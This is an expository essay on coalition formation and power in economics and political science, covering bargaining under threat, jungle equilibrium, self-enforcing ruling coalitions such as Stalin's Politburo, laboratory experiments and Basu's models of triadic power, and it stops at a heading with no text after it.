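# When Cooperation Leads to Dominance: Coalitions, Unequal Power and Concentrated Control

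## What counts as cooperation, power and dominance?

A coalition is a set of agents who coordinate their actions, whether or not anyone can enforce their agreement. Political parties, price-fixing cartels, customs unions and military alliances are all coalitions. Economists and political scientists study which coalitions form, how members divide their joint gains, and who is left out. They also study power within coalitions, because members who had good reasons to join sometimes find later that one partner, or a small inner circle, gives the orders.

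Much of the difficulty appears even in a small game. Ana, Ben and Cleo have 100 to divide, and any two of them can settle the division by voting for it. Any pair is therefore a winning coalition, a group that can impose its will on everyone else under the rules in force. Suppose Ana and Ben vote for 50 each, leaving Cleo with nothing. Cleo can then offer Ben 60 and keep 40, which both of them prefer, so they form a new majority. Ana now has nothing, but she can win Cleo over by offering 50 each. An equal split is also unstable, because any two of them can raise their shares from about 33 to 50 by excluding the third.

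Every division has this problem. A pair can take 100 with its two votes, so a stable division would have to give every pair at least 100 between them. The amounts for the three pairs would then add up to at least 300. Each person belongs to two pairs, so that sum counts every share twice, and the total would have to be at least 150, but there is only 100. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, trace the concept to work by Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley in 1953. The core of the three-person majority game is empty, a textbook result that Aumann, in *Lectures on Game Theory*, derives for a pot of size 1.

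Many political scientists counted results of this kind against majority rule. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, described the worry that a society with no stable outcome might keep changing in circles. But people can still settle on an outcome when the core is empty. Narahari (2012), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, gives two reasons why players might keep a division that some coalition could improve on. A binding contract may hold a member who would like to defect, and without a contract, a member may still stay for fear of doing worse in the next round of bargaining.

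Real players do reach deals, and often include everyone rather than a bare majority. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a version of this game in threes, with 12 points to divide, two votes needed and the same partners for ten rounds. Of the deals with complete records, 57.8% included all three players. Every player was human, but the researchers presented some to their partners as AI. In groups with both labels, the "AI" players earned about £0.12 a round less than the others, even when all three had agreed. Nobody had an extra vote or a stronger position under the rules, so unanimous agreement is poor evidence of equal terms even among players with equal formal power.

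The instability disappears if no division can pass without Ana, though she still needs one other vote. The core then contains exactly one division, which gives Ana 100 and the others nothing. If Ben held 5, Ana and Cleo would share only 95 and could take the full 100 by excluding him. The same argument applies to Cleo. Aumann describes this structure as a market with one buyer and two sellers, and attributes the sellers' zero to cutthroat competition between them. The core identifies stable divisions, and these can be very lopsided. Other solutions give an indispensable player less than everything. The Shapley value, which averages what each player adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble, gives Ana two thirds and the others a sixth each. Aumann regards this as something like a reasonable compromise.

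### What refusal would bring

A choice is individually rational if it leaves the chooser at least as well off as refusing would. In the game where Ana is indispensable, neither Ben nor Cleo can get anything alone, so it is individually rational for them to accept nothing. The alternative to agreement may be very bad, possibly because of something the other party does, and the worse it is, the less an agreement has to offer to meet this condition.

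In a simple example, two farmers, Mara and Tom, each grow 10 sacks of grain a year, but could grow 30 between them if they shared a plough team. Tom is stronger, and if they fail to agree he will raid Mara's barn. He would take 8 sacks and the fight would ruin 4, leaving Mara with 2 and Tom with 14. John Nash's bargaining solution selects the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If grain can pass freely between them, this means equal gains. Together they would have 30 sacks with a deal and 16 without one, so each gains 7.

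| Situation | Mara | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never deal with each other | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Talks fail and Tom raids | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| They agree, with the raid possible | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| They agree, with no raid possible | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The no-interaction baseline is what a party would have if it had never dealt with the others, which is 10 sacks each in this example. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the others then do to it. Here Mara would get 2 sacks and Tom 14. Mara is right to accept 9, because she would otherwise get 2, and nobody fights or wastes grain. But she still ends up with 1 sack fewer than if she had never dealt with Tom, and 6 fewer than in a bargain free of threats, even though he never carries out his raid.

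*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses this distinction to model bargaining between humans and AI systems. In the model, the weaker side's disagreement payoff is (1 − δ) times its baseline, where δ is the fraction of the baseline it loses if talks fail. For Mara, δ is 0.8. If δ were zero, the two quantities would be equal, and any deal she would accept would leave her at least as well off as before. As δ grows, so does the range of deals she would accept even though they leave her worse off than having no neighbour. Bargaining theory guarantees a party only its disagreement payoff. Mohseni does not offer the baseline as a standard of justice either. A deal that gave Mara 11 and Tom 19 would leave her above her baseline, but someone who cares about fair division could still object to it.

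Mara's position also depends on her outside option, the best she can do without joining a given agreement. If a miller in the next town, beyond Tom's reach, would hire her for 12 sacks, Tom has to offer at least 12 or lose her. If the miller would pay only 4, she is still better off taking Tom's 9. An outside option can therefore undo the effect of a threat, but only if it is good enough and the stronger party cannot spoil it.

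### Efficiency in the jungle

The bargain under threat of a raid is Pareto efficient, which means that no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. In the model in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007), coercion alone also produces a Pareto efficient outcome. The jungle has a fixed stock of goods, agents who can each consume only so much, and a ranking of the agents by strength that everybody knows. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything in the process. There is no ownership and no trade. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent can do better by taking unclaimed goods or goods held by a weaker agent. One can construct an equilibrium by letting the strongest agent choose what he likes best, then the next strongest choose from what remains, and so on down the ranking.

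Suppose three agents face a winter with three cabins, and each can occupy one. The scores, out of 10, show how well off each agent would be in each cabin.

| Agent | Stone cabin | Log cabin | Hut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Middle | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Weakest | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The strongest agent takes the stone cabin, the middle one takes the log cabin, and the weakest gets the hut, for scores of 10, 7 and 1. This outcome is Pareto efficient because the strongest and middle agents already have their favourites, so no change can help the weakest without hurting one of them. If the strongest and the weakest swap homes, the scores become 8, 7 and 10. The strongest loses 2 and the weakest gains 9, so if it makes sense to add scores across people, the total rises from 18 to 25. Welfare, meaning how well off all the affected agents are, has then risen a good deal. Pareto efficiency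 does not capture this gain, because both allocations are Pareto efficient.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a jungle equilibrium exists under standard assumptions about preferences and limits on consumption, and that with smooth preferences and limits it is also unique and Pareto efficient. To see why it is efficient, suppose another allocation helped somebody and harmed nobody. The strongest agent whose bundle differs in that allocation could have taken his new bundle when his turn came, because everyone stronger holds the same bundle in both allocations. He chose one he liked better, so the new allocation makes him worse off, which contradicts the supposition.

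The efficiency theorem depends on its assumptions. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) describes three agents and one unit of each of three goods. An agent can hold at most one unit in total, and his score is the sum of his three amounts plus their product. Suppose each agent holds one whole good, and a stronger agent can rob only one weaker agent at a time. Nobody can improve on his score of 1, because a robber who mixes two goods has none of the third, so the product stays at zero. Everyone would score 1 + 1/27 if each held a third of every good, so the first allocation is inefficient. Efficiency returns if the strong can rob several people at once, so efficiency is not much of a reason to favour an outcome. For houses, Richter and Rubinstein prove a converse, that every Pareto efficient allocation is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of strength.

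To explain the purpose of his model, Rubinstein asks lecture audiences to imagine the opening class of an economics course at the "University of the Jungle". Ordinary economics students learn that a market equilibrium exists and is efficient, and they tend to take this as an argument for markets. Jungle students would learn corresponding theorems about the jungle, with the ranking of strength in place of initial wealth, though Rubinstein does not recommend the jungle. He holds that how one judges either system depends on whether one accepts its initial distribution of property or strength.

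Defenders of markets can answer that markets reward people for producing things. Rubinstein replies that the jungle rewards people for becoming strong, and that a society can use strength to defend itself. This reply seems to be the weaker part of his case. In separate remarks at the end of the same article, Piccione concedes that efficiency is less secure once somebody has to produce the goods, since the strongest agent may seize inputs in a way that satisfies him but needlessly impoverishes those below him. The comparison is still a useful warning against inferring that an outcome is good because it is efficient. The model also leaves out the harm of living at another's mercy, because its agents care only about the goods they hold. Nor can agents form coalitions in the model, so two weak agents can never combine to hold off a strong one.

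### Leadership, dominance and capture

Outside the jungle, strength often comes from allies. A coalition can serve all its members at the expense of outsiders, as when a cartel raises its members' profits by charging customers more. It can also serve some members and subordinate the others. Mara and Tom's partnership is a coalition that produces 50% more grain than they could grow apart, but Tom gets all of the increase and one of Mara's sacks as well.

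Power asymmetry is a difference in what agents can take, withhold or impose on one another. It is nearly universal, and much of it is harmless. Dominance is narrower: one member or subgroup can set terms that the others cannot refuse, leave or overturn without an intolerable loss. Autonomy is a member's ability to refuse terms, leave or help change the rules without such a loss. Which losses are tolerable is a matter of judgement, so dominance and autonomy both come in degrees. A formal right to refuse does not settle whether a member is autonomous. Mara has that right, but she would lose 7 of her 9 sacks by using it.

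By this standard, Ana and Ben do not dominate Cleo when they first vote themselves 50 each. Cleo gets no money that day, but she keeps her vote, so the next time there is something to divide she can break up their majority by offering one of them a better deal. The circling that troubled the critics of majority rule protects her. She loses that protection if Ana and Ben use their majority to abolish her vote. She then has nothing to offer either of them, and they can set her terms for as long as they stay together. They may not stay together, since an inner group that has expelled one member may go on to expel another.

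Leadership can look much like dominance from the outside. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have three farms along one canal and choose Ana to run the gates. Every morning she decides who gets water, and the other two comply. At the monthly meeting, any two of them can replace her after an evening's argument. Ben and Cleo keep their autonomy because they can easily withdraw their consent to her orders. Now suppose that after some years only Ana knows how to work the gates, and that without her the crops would die within a week. Her morning orders may not have changed, and Ben and Cleo can still vote her out, but they would lose the harvest. Ana now dominates them, even if she shares the water as fairly as before. To tell the two arrangements apart, an observer would have to know what happens when a farm refuses, because the orders and the compliance can look the same in both.

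Capture is the use of a shared institution to benefit a subgroup that has gained control of it. If Ana and Ben gain control of the canal's common repair fund and spend it on their own ditches, they have captured the fund. Capture and dominance often go together, but either can occur alone. A fair-minded gatekeeper captures nothing but still dominates the others if removing the gatekeeper would harm them too much. Ana and Ben have captured the fund for a season without dominating anyone if Ben can be shamed into voting with Cleo at the next meeting.

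## Who ends up ruling when allies cannot bind themselves?

Ana and Ben could abolish Cleo's vote, but whether Ben should agree depends on what would happen to him afterwards. Suppose that instead of one vote each, Ana has 5 units of power, Ben has 4 and Cleo has 3, and that any person or group with more than half of the total can permanently expel the rest. Ana and Ben have 9 of the 12 units, so they can expel Cleo. Once Cleo is gone, Ana has 5 of the remaining 9 units and can expel Ben too. She may promise not to, and may mean it at the time, but no court can hold her to it. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a credible promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Ben does better to refuse and keep Cleo, because he can outweigh Ana only with Cleo's help.

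*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; final version published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*) builds a general theory of ruling groups on this kind of reasoning. The three economists had dictatorships and juntas in mind, but the theory applies to any group whose majority can throw out the minority and keep the proceeds.

### How the bargaining works

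Each member has a fixed amount of power, known to everyone. This power might consist of soldiers, money or loyal officials, and the model ignores the chance that supporters desert. A group's power is the sum of its members' power. To impose its will, a subgroup must hold more than a fraction α of the current group's power, where α is at least one half and less than one. At α = 1/2, a subgroup needs a simple majority of power, though not necessarily of people.

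*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) turns the bargaining into a simple laboratory game. A randomly chosen member proposes a ruling group that includes her and has enough power to exceed the threshold. The others in the proposed group vote in turn, and everyone outside it counts as voting no. If the yes votes carry enough power, the people outside are permanently removed and the survivors begin a new round. If the proposal fails, the next proposer is chosen at random from those who have not yet had a turn. The game ends when a group agrees to keep all its current members, or when everyone has had a turn without success, and the remaining members divide the spoils.

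A member's payoff rises with her share of the ruling group's power, and the examples here assume that the two are proportional. If Ana, Ben and Cleo rule together and divide a pot of 120, they get 50, 40 and 30, and anyone they expelled gets nothing. Each member therefore gets more when her partners are weaker. A strong member can't attract partners by offering them more than their proportional share, because nothing would stop him from going back on the offer later.

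Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also derived the ruling group from four axioms, without any bargaining procedure. First, somebody has to rule, and the rulers have to come from the existing group. Second, their combined power has to exceed the threshold. Third, the ruling group has to be self-enforcing, which means that no subgroup is both able and willing to take over by expelling the rest. Fourth, if several subgroups meet these conditions, the one with the least power rules, because its members all get more in it than they would in any of the others. They proved that the bargaining and the axioms lead to the same ruling group and that, ties aside, there is only one.

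The axioms give a procedure for finding who rules. Among the smaller subgroups whose power exceeds the threshold, the weakest one that would not itself break up rules. If there is no such subgroup, the whole group rules. Applying the same procedure to a subgroup shows whether it would break up. The procedure always ends because the subgroups get smaller at every step and a single person has nobody to expel.

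### Who survives a purge

The table shows the results for a few groups at α = 1/2.

| Members' power | A subgroup needs more than | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 5 alone |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | Everyone |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 11 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 11.5 | 4, 7 and 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 21 | Everyone |

A pair always breaks up unless its members are exactly equal, because the stronger one alone holds a majority of the pair's power. This protects Ana, Ben and Cleo. Only pairs could take over their group, and in every pair the weaker partner would be removed next.

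If four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest cannot rule alone, since the other three have 12 units between them. He cannot find partners either, because in any pair or trio he would outweigh the others and could expel them. The three weaker members have a majority without him and are safe from one another, so they expel him.

In the group of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest member loses instead. The three weaker members again have a majority, with 13 units, but the one with 7 would then outweigh the other two. The only safe trio is 4, 7 and 10, where the strongest faces 11 units. The member with 2 units is left out because it is too weak to help restrain anyone. Members survive when the others need them as a check on somebody else, so neither strength nor weakness protects a member in itself.

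In the group of five, everyone has become such a check. The four weaker members have 22 units to the strongest member's 20 and could expel him. But the members with 3, 4 and 5 would then expel the one with 10, so he refuses to take part. In any smaller group that includes the member with 20, that member could overpower the rest. The group of five holds together because every majority that could take it over would itself break up.

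Sometimes several subgroups are safe, and members then choose the one with the weakest partners. Suppose four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 6. Any three of them have a majority and could trust one another. The member with 5, for example, gets 5/12 of the spoils alongside 3 and 4, but only a third alongside 4 and 6. The three weakest therefore expel the strongest, even though that member has only one unit more power than the second strongest.

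Because everyone looks ahead, there is at most one round of expulsions. The long sequences of purges familiar from history require something from outside the model, such as a death, a shift in power or a miscalculation.

### Nearly equal members

If members have almost equal power, only certain group sizes are stable at α = 1/2. One person is stable, but a pair is not. A group of three is stable because only a pair could take it over, and that pair would then break up. In a group of four, five or six, some trio has more than half of the power and expels the rest. In a group of seven, no trio has enough power, and a subgroup of four, five or six would break up, so all seven stay. The next stable size is 15, where no seven members have more than half of the power. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

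The sequence changes if the members are exactly equal. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey by Egorov and Sonin (2026), describes a club of oligarchs with one vote each, where the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Two equal members tie, so neither can expel the other. In a club of three, any two can therefore safely expel the third. Three members with 100 units of power each are not safe from one another, but they would be if they had 100, 101 and 102. Since a difference too small to observe can decide the outcome, little can be inferred from a real council having seven members.

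### How a stricter rule can cost a member her place

A higher threshold can leave people less protected, even though it makes expulsion harder. At α = 0.6, a subgroup of Ana, Ben and Cleo needs more than 7.2 of the 12 units to expel someone. Ana and Ben have 9 together, so they can still expel Cleo. Ana then has 5 of the remaining 9 units, or 56%, which is too little to expel Ben. The stricter rule has solved the commitment problem between Ana and Ben, so Ben no longer has any reason to protect Cleo.

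Cleo cannot save herself by approaching Ana first, because Ana would hold 5 of the pair's 8 units (62.5%), enough to expel Cleo even under the stricter rule. If α were 0.75 or higher, no pair could expel the third member, and all three would stay. A supermajority rule therefore protects outsiders if it stops the first expulsion, but harms them if it stops only the second.

With nearly equal members and a required majority of 60% (α = 0.6), the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12, so a trio that would survive under simple majority loses a member. Raising the required majority by a few percentage points therefore doesn't guarantee members more protection, though other kinds of rule may protect them better.

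### Larger than necessary, and not always a dictatorship

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that coalitions tend to be just large enough to win, because extra members take a share of the spoils without being needed for victory. Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, this size principle favours a coalition of Ben and Cleo, whose 7 units are the smallest majority. But Cleo would be foolish to agree, because Ben could then expel her. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) draws the same contrast with Riker, noting that the stable coalition need not be minimal. The fourth axiom keeps part of Riker's logic, since members still want the weakest winning group among those that will last.

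Some evidence counts against bare majorities. Egorov and Sonin cite Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), who found that ruling coalitions in Africa were relatively large and represented ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. Egorov and Sonin think this finding fits the model well, but it also fits other explanations. A ruler who feared rebellion by excluded groups would also share power widely, even if nobody in the inner circle worried about the next purge.

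The economist Gordon Tullock conjectured that juntas end in personal rule. In the framework of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), the conjecture does not hold in general, because a junta can last without a dominant leader or an enforceable constitution as long as its members need one another for protection. They had already predicted in their 2006 paper that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, because pairs are fragile.

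Tullock's conjecture is more plausible over a longer period, when members die and nobody replaces them. If Cleo dies, Ana expels Ben. If one of seven nearly equal members dies, three of the remaining six take over. When one of those three dies, two are left, and one expels the other. To avoid this, a junta has to recruit replacements, and each new member changes the balance of power among the old ones. The model therefore allows for juntas that last for years and still end in personal rule.

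### Stalin's circle

The best-known application concerns the Politburo, the top committee of the Soviet Communist Party, around Stalin's death in March 1953. Egorov and Sonin give Stalin a power of 20, the former secret police chief Lavrentii Beria 10, and Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin 3, 4 and 5. In the model, all five are safe while Stalin is alive. When he dies, the three weakest have a combined power of 12 against Beria's 10, and they eliminate him. Beria's colleagues did arrest him that June, and he was dead by the end of the year.

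These illustrative weights were chosen to fit the story, not measured. If the three weakest keep their weights, the result for Beria is the same whether he has 6 units or 11. The stability of the full group is much more sensitive to the weights. With the others unchanged, the group is stable only if Stalin's power is between 19 and 22. At 18.5 the others would join him in expelling Khrushchev, and at 22.5 he would rule alone.

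Some historical evidence supports the idea that Stalin needed allies. Egorov and Sonin draw on a study of his last decade by the historians Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk to describe a balance of power in which even Stalin had to build temporary coalitions before he could act. But this is far from showing that each man in the circle stayed loyal because he foresaw a particular chain of expulsions.

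The years after Beria's fall fit the numbers less well. According to the model, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin should have formed a stable trio. But Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and in 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by most of the party's leading committee to remove him. In 1958 he took the premiership from Bulganin, so the man with the lowest weight ended up ruling. Khrushchev's power probably grew as he placed his supporters in the party organisation, which could reconcile the outcome with the model. But if the weights can be changed afterwards to match the winner, the case only illustrates the mechanism and does not test it.

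### Do people look two steps ahead?

Ben will refuse only if he thinks past the deal on offer to the one that will follow it. Jandoc and Juarez tested whether people do this with 132 students at the University of Hawaii. The students played repeatedly in groups of three, with changing partners. The players in each group had powers of 20, 35 and 45, and the pot was usually $5. No player had a majority alone but every pair did, so the theory predicts that all three will stay.

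They did so in only about 30% of the early paid games and 40% of the later ones. More than half of the first few games ended with one person taking the whole pot. Players with 35 units were especially keen on pairs, and 73% of their opening proposals were to pair with the weakest player. About half of the weakest players accepted when offered a pair.

Jandoc and Juarez calculated that offering a pair to the weakest player was worth $2.84 on average to a player with 35 units, while proposing that all three stay was worth $1.80. Stronger players had good reason to depart from the theory's prediction because so many weak players failed to see the second expulsion coming. Weak players had more to learn, and the rise in three-person coalitions over the session suggests that some of them learned it. When the pot in the last game rose to $50, the proportion of three-person coalitions reached 62%,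 against 40% with smaller pots. This difference could have been due to chance when session averages were compared, but a regression across all the games suggested a real effect.

In some games, the stronger player in the final pair could have taken everything but settled for a share. The model does not account for this restraint. Jandoc and Juarez suggest that fairness or reciprocity may explain it, since a strong player in one game might be weak in the next. Still, weak players who relied on it took a considerable risk, at least in the early games.

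### Hidden and growing power

The students could see everyone's power on a screen, but real allies have to guess, and small errors can be disastrous. Suppose three members have 3, 4 and 5 units, and a fourth member's power is uncertain. The three have 12 units together, so they can expel him if he has 11, but he can expel all of them if he has 13. An ambitious member therefore has a reason to look weaker than he is until he passes 12, and the others have a reason to move against him early, perhaps on mistaken suspicion.

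Hidden information is central to related work by Milan Svolik. As Gehlbach and colleagues describe it, a dictator's supporters cannot fully observe what he is doing, and he cannot credibly promise to respect their position. He can therefore gather power at their expense, in some cases until he rules alone. Even supporters who understand the danger may miss their chance to act. Svolik's work thus gives Tullock's conjecture some support that the model with known power does not.

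Growing power creates a problem even when everybody can see it. Egorov and Sonin imagine a ruling party with three factions that have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, in which the leader's faction gains one unit each term. If the strongest faction leads, its power rises to 6, then 7, then 8, and at 8 it outweighs the other two together. The smaller factions can prevent this by replacing the leader in time. Their best choice is a leader from the weakest faction, because that delays the next replacement longest.

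The factions have little time to act. Under Egorov and Sonin's general rule, they have to move before the leader's power equals that of the others combined, which here means while the leader's power is still 6. But in Egorov and Sonin's own numerical example, the factions wait until it is 7, when the two smaller factions have exactly half of the total and so no majority. Factions in a real party would have to judge the moment with much poorer information.

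Egorov and Sonin cite Mexico's long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party and the Chinese Communist Party after Mao as parties that managed to rotate their leaders. But they also note in their survey's introduction that the Chinese government has since removed restrictions on the power of the paramount leader. Rotation may have worked for decades because the factions restrained one another, but this did not bind them to continue it.

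### If exiles can return

If Cleo could return after Ana and Ben expelled her, Ben could recall her if Ana turned on him, and together they would outweigh Ana by 7 units to 5. Ben would therefore be safer in a pair with Ana and have less reason to defend Cleo from expulsion. Cleo's safety in the original game depends on expulsion being permanent. Weak parties can also unite against a strong one without expelling anybody, which is a different problem.

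The 2008 model assumes that expulsion is permanent, which fits executions better than lost offices. In Svolik's data, which Gehlbach and colleagues report, about a third of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved overt violence, so many fallen rulers may survive to try again. In another model in their survey, by Egorov and Sonin, the winner of each power struggle chooses whether to kill the loser, and a spared loser becomes the next challenger. Two patterns can then persist. Rivals may spare each other and alternate in power, or each winner may kill the loser because a rival who has killed before would be dangerous to spare. Whether an expulsion is permanent is therefore the winner's choice, and it depends on what earlier rulers did.

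Jandoc and Juarez (2017) studied versions of the coalition game in which losers may take part in later coalitions and winners gain power from their share of the spoils. They also considered equal shares, which can change the outcome in the group of 3, 4, 5 and 6. If every member of a ruling trio gets a third, the member with 5 units no longer has a reason to prefer 3 and 4 as partners to 4 and 6. Equal shares therefore give the strongest member, who was certain to lose under proportional shares, a chance of staying.

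### When allies can fix the division in advance

In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested how much it matters that allies cannot settle their shares before they join. They put 240 participants at Wuhan University into groups of four, changing the groups every round. Three players in each group had 4 votes each, and the fourth had either 7 or 9. Players who together held a majority of votes could form a coalition and divide a prize. The strong player therefore needed only one partner, while the weak players could win on their own only if all three joined together.

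In some sessions, the players voted on the coalition and a binding division of the prize at the same time. The strong player then did about equally well with 7 votes or 9. In other sessions, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize later, and the division needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 7 votes and one partner had 7 of 11, which was not enough to dictate the division. With 9 of 13, he could take everything. Under these rules, a strong player with 9 votes was in the winning coalition significantly less often than one with 7, and earned less on average.

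The player with 9 votes remained at a disadvantage even in groups that could discuss their intended divisions before forming a coalition. This supports the model's conclusion that power can make a person unwelcome as an ally when promises are not binding. The result is weaker evidence for chains of expulsion, because any two of the three weak players had exactly two thirds of their coalition's votes, just short of what they needed to cut out the third. The voting rule protected them from one another, whereas Ana, Ben and Cleo have to rely on mutual fear.

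Many other models of coalitions assume that the division holds. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), for example, treats a coalition as a single player once its members have signed, and the members never revisit their shares. The paper warns that renegotiation would probably change its results on whether everybody eventually joins. Whether shares can be renegotiated also matters a great deal to Cleo. If a court could enforce the division, Ana could guarantee Ben his proportional 53 of the pot of 120, up from the 40 he gets when all three rule. Ana's own share would rise from 50 to 67. Both would gain by expelling Cleo, and Ben's share would be safe afterwards.

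## Why accept an agreement that leaves you worse off?

Cleo's partners could throw her out because they had more power than she did. A ruler with no army and no supporters can also exploit people if everyone else would stop dealing with anyone who refuses him. *One Kind of Power* (Basu, 1986) models such a king, whom all his subjects obey although they would all be better off without him.

### A king whom nobody supports

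Suppose Ana has 3 units of bread, Ben has 3 of oil and Cleo has 3 of salt. Each trader's utility, a measure of well-being, is the product of the amounts of the three goods that trader consumes, so anyone who lacks one of the goods scores zero. Left to themselves, they trade until each has one unit of everything and scores 1. Then a king demands one unit from each trader and gives nothing back. Each now has 2 units to trade, ends up with two thirds of a unit of each good, and scores 8/27, or about 0.30. With n traders who start with e units each, the score falls from (e/n)ⁿ to ((e − 1)/n)ⁿ.

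The king counts a subject as disloyal if she withholds what she owes him or trades with someone disloyal. Suppose Ana expects Ben and Cleo to stay loyal. If she keeps her third unit, she expects neither of them to trade with her, which would leave her with 3 units of bread, no oil, no salt and a score of zero. She hands over the unit because a score of 0.30 is better than zero. Ben and Cleo hand over theirs for the same reason.

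In a more familiar kind of dictatorship, people obey because the ruler's punishment would be worse than obeying. Basu's king doesn't need to punish Ana, because Ben and Cleo would shun her if she refused him. Even without a king, the traders could be stuck with a custom of throwing away one unit each, if they shunned anyone who broke it and anyone who dealt with the offender. Basu took the idea from George Akerlof's 1976 model of caste, in which people enforce the rules for fear of being shunned themselves.

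Ana's fear makes sense only if Ben would shun her. Once she has refused, Ben scores zero whatever he does. Without her he has no bread, and if he trades with her he expects Cleo to shun him, which leaves him without salt. If the king punishes nobody, Ben is therefore indifferent between joining the boycott and breaking it. Even the slightest displeasure from the king would be enough to make him join. In a large market where people could manage without any single good, Ben would have his own reason to join, because he would lose all his other partners if he dealt with one outcast.

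The same arithmetic implies that the king could take more. If he demanded 2 units, each subject would score 1/27, which is still better than zero. Basu suspects that the subjects' beliefs would limit him before the arithmetic did, since a subject who faces a heavier demand may start to doubt that the others will go on paying.

Basu had in mind the political case of Communist Eastern Europe, as the Czech writer Václav Havel described it in 1978. Havel's greengrocer puts a slogan about the workers of the world in his window. He does not believe in it, but his superiors might harass him if he refused. They do not believe in it either, and would harass him because they are under the same pressure. For Havel, everyone is "both a victim and a supporter of the system". Basu's model shows that such a system is logically possible, which is all he meant it to show.

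Obedience is therefore poor evidence of support. Basu adds a second province, whose people want only one another's goods. With three traders holding 3 units each, they score 0.30 if they pay the king and 1 minus whatever they lose from his displeasure if they refuse. They refuse as long as that loss is below about 0.70. A visitor would probably admire them and despise the fawning subjects of the first province, even though those subjects may care less about the king's favour. The two groups behave differently because they need to trade with different people.

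Beliefs can also enrich a go-between without leaving anyone worse off. In another of Basu's models, several officials control different permits, and each wants one from the next official in the ring. They are too scrupulous to sell permits but will do favours for a man of influence because they expect him to return them. Suppose a permit is worth 5 to the official who wants it, and each irregular favour causes the giver guilt equivalent to a loss of 2. An official who does two favours, one for a colleague and one for the go-between, still gains 1. The go-between started with nothing and collects permits for himself. He would lose his role if officials could sell permits openly, or if pairs of officials happened to want each other's permits.

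### The landlord, the merchant and the labourer

Basu's third model concerns a village with a labourer, a landlord and a merchant. The labourer can work for the landlord, and both of them buy goods from the merchant. Economists had usually assumed that the harshest thing a landlord could do was make a take-it-or-leave-it offer barely better for the labourer than not working for him. Basu showed that a landlord can leave the labourer even worse off by involving the merchant.

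In an example with invented numbers, the labourer has some savings and scores 10 if he buys from the merchant and does no work for the landlord. He would score only 7 if he couldn't deal with anyone. The effort of the job would lower his score by 6, so he would normally refuse any wage below 6. The landlord then announces that if the labourer refuses the job, he will stop buying from any merchant who serves the labourer. The merchant makes a profit of 5 on the landlord's purchases and only 2 on the labourer's, so he will drop the labourer if he has to choose.

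The labourer now scores 7 if he refuses the job, so he will accept a wage of 3, which also gives him 10 + 3 − 6 = 7. He ends up 3 points worse off than if he had bought his goods from the merchant and never met the landlord. His position resembles Mara's when she accepted 9 sacks under threat of a raid, but the landlord says only that he will refuse to trade with certain people. He is ordinarily free to do that, and it involves no violence.

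In a footnote, Basu raises a serious objection that he takes from Amartya Sen. Suppose the labourer refuses and the merchant goes on serving him. The landlord has already lost the labourer, so boycotting the merchant would gain him nothing and deprive him of the merchant's goods. If the merchant sees this, he can ignore the threat, and the labourer can safely refuse. Basu answers that people do make threats in reality, and that a landlord may have a reputation for vindictiveness. The appeal to reputation is the better answer, because a landlord who will hire many labourers over the years may recover the losses from one boycott through lower wages later.

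In *A new and robust subgame perfect equilibrium in a model of triadic power relations*, Hatlebakk (2002) developed a version in which the landlord, labourer and merchant interact repeatedly, with no final round. The merchant receives a share of the extra profit from the labourer's bad contract, so he has something to lose if he stops cooperating with the landlord. The labourer does as badly as in Basu's model, while the landlord and the merchant both do better than in a single round.

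*Triadic power relations in rural Nepal* (Hatlebakk, 2011) shows that in a village with one landlord and several merchants, the landlord's threat can be credible without repeated interaction. The landlord loses little by shopping elsewhere, so he can easily punish a merchant who serves the labourer. Having more merchants, which would normally help a poor customer, here makes the threat easier to carry out and gives each merchant a reason to turn the labourer away.

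Hatlebakk also tested the model on wages from a household survey in Nepal, part of the World Bank's Living Standards Measurement Study. In the model, wages depend on the number of landlords, the distances to merchants and outside markets, and the labourers' characteristics. Hatlebakk had included outside markets in an earlier version because a labourer who can trade cheaply elsewhere has less to fear from a local boycott. The data supported the model. In particular, the merchants' influence on wages depended on the number of landlords.

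That last result is the most telling, because a limited choice of employers could explain low wages in villages with few landlords, but not why the merchants' influence varies with the number of landlords. Still, nobody observed a landlord threatening a merchant, and the recorded wages may be a poor measure of how good or bad the whole bargain was. Most farm labourers in the survey reported daily wages, although statistical analysis suggested that many villages used long-term contracts. *Attached Labor in Nepal* (Hatlebakk, 2004) reports visits to some of the villages, where the daily wage was in some cases only one part of a contract tying the labourer to a landlord.

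### Signing people up one at a time

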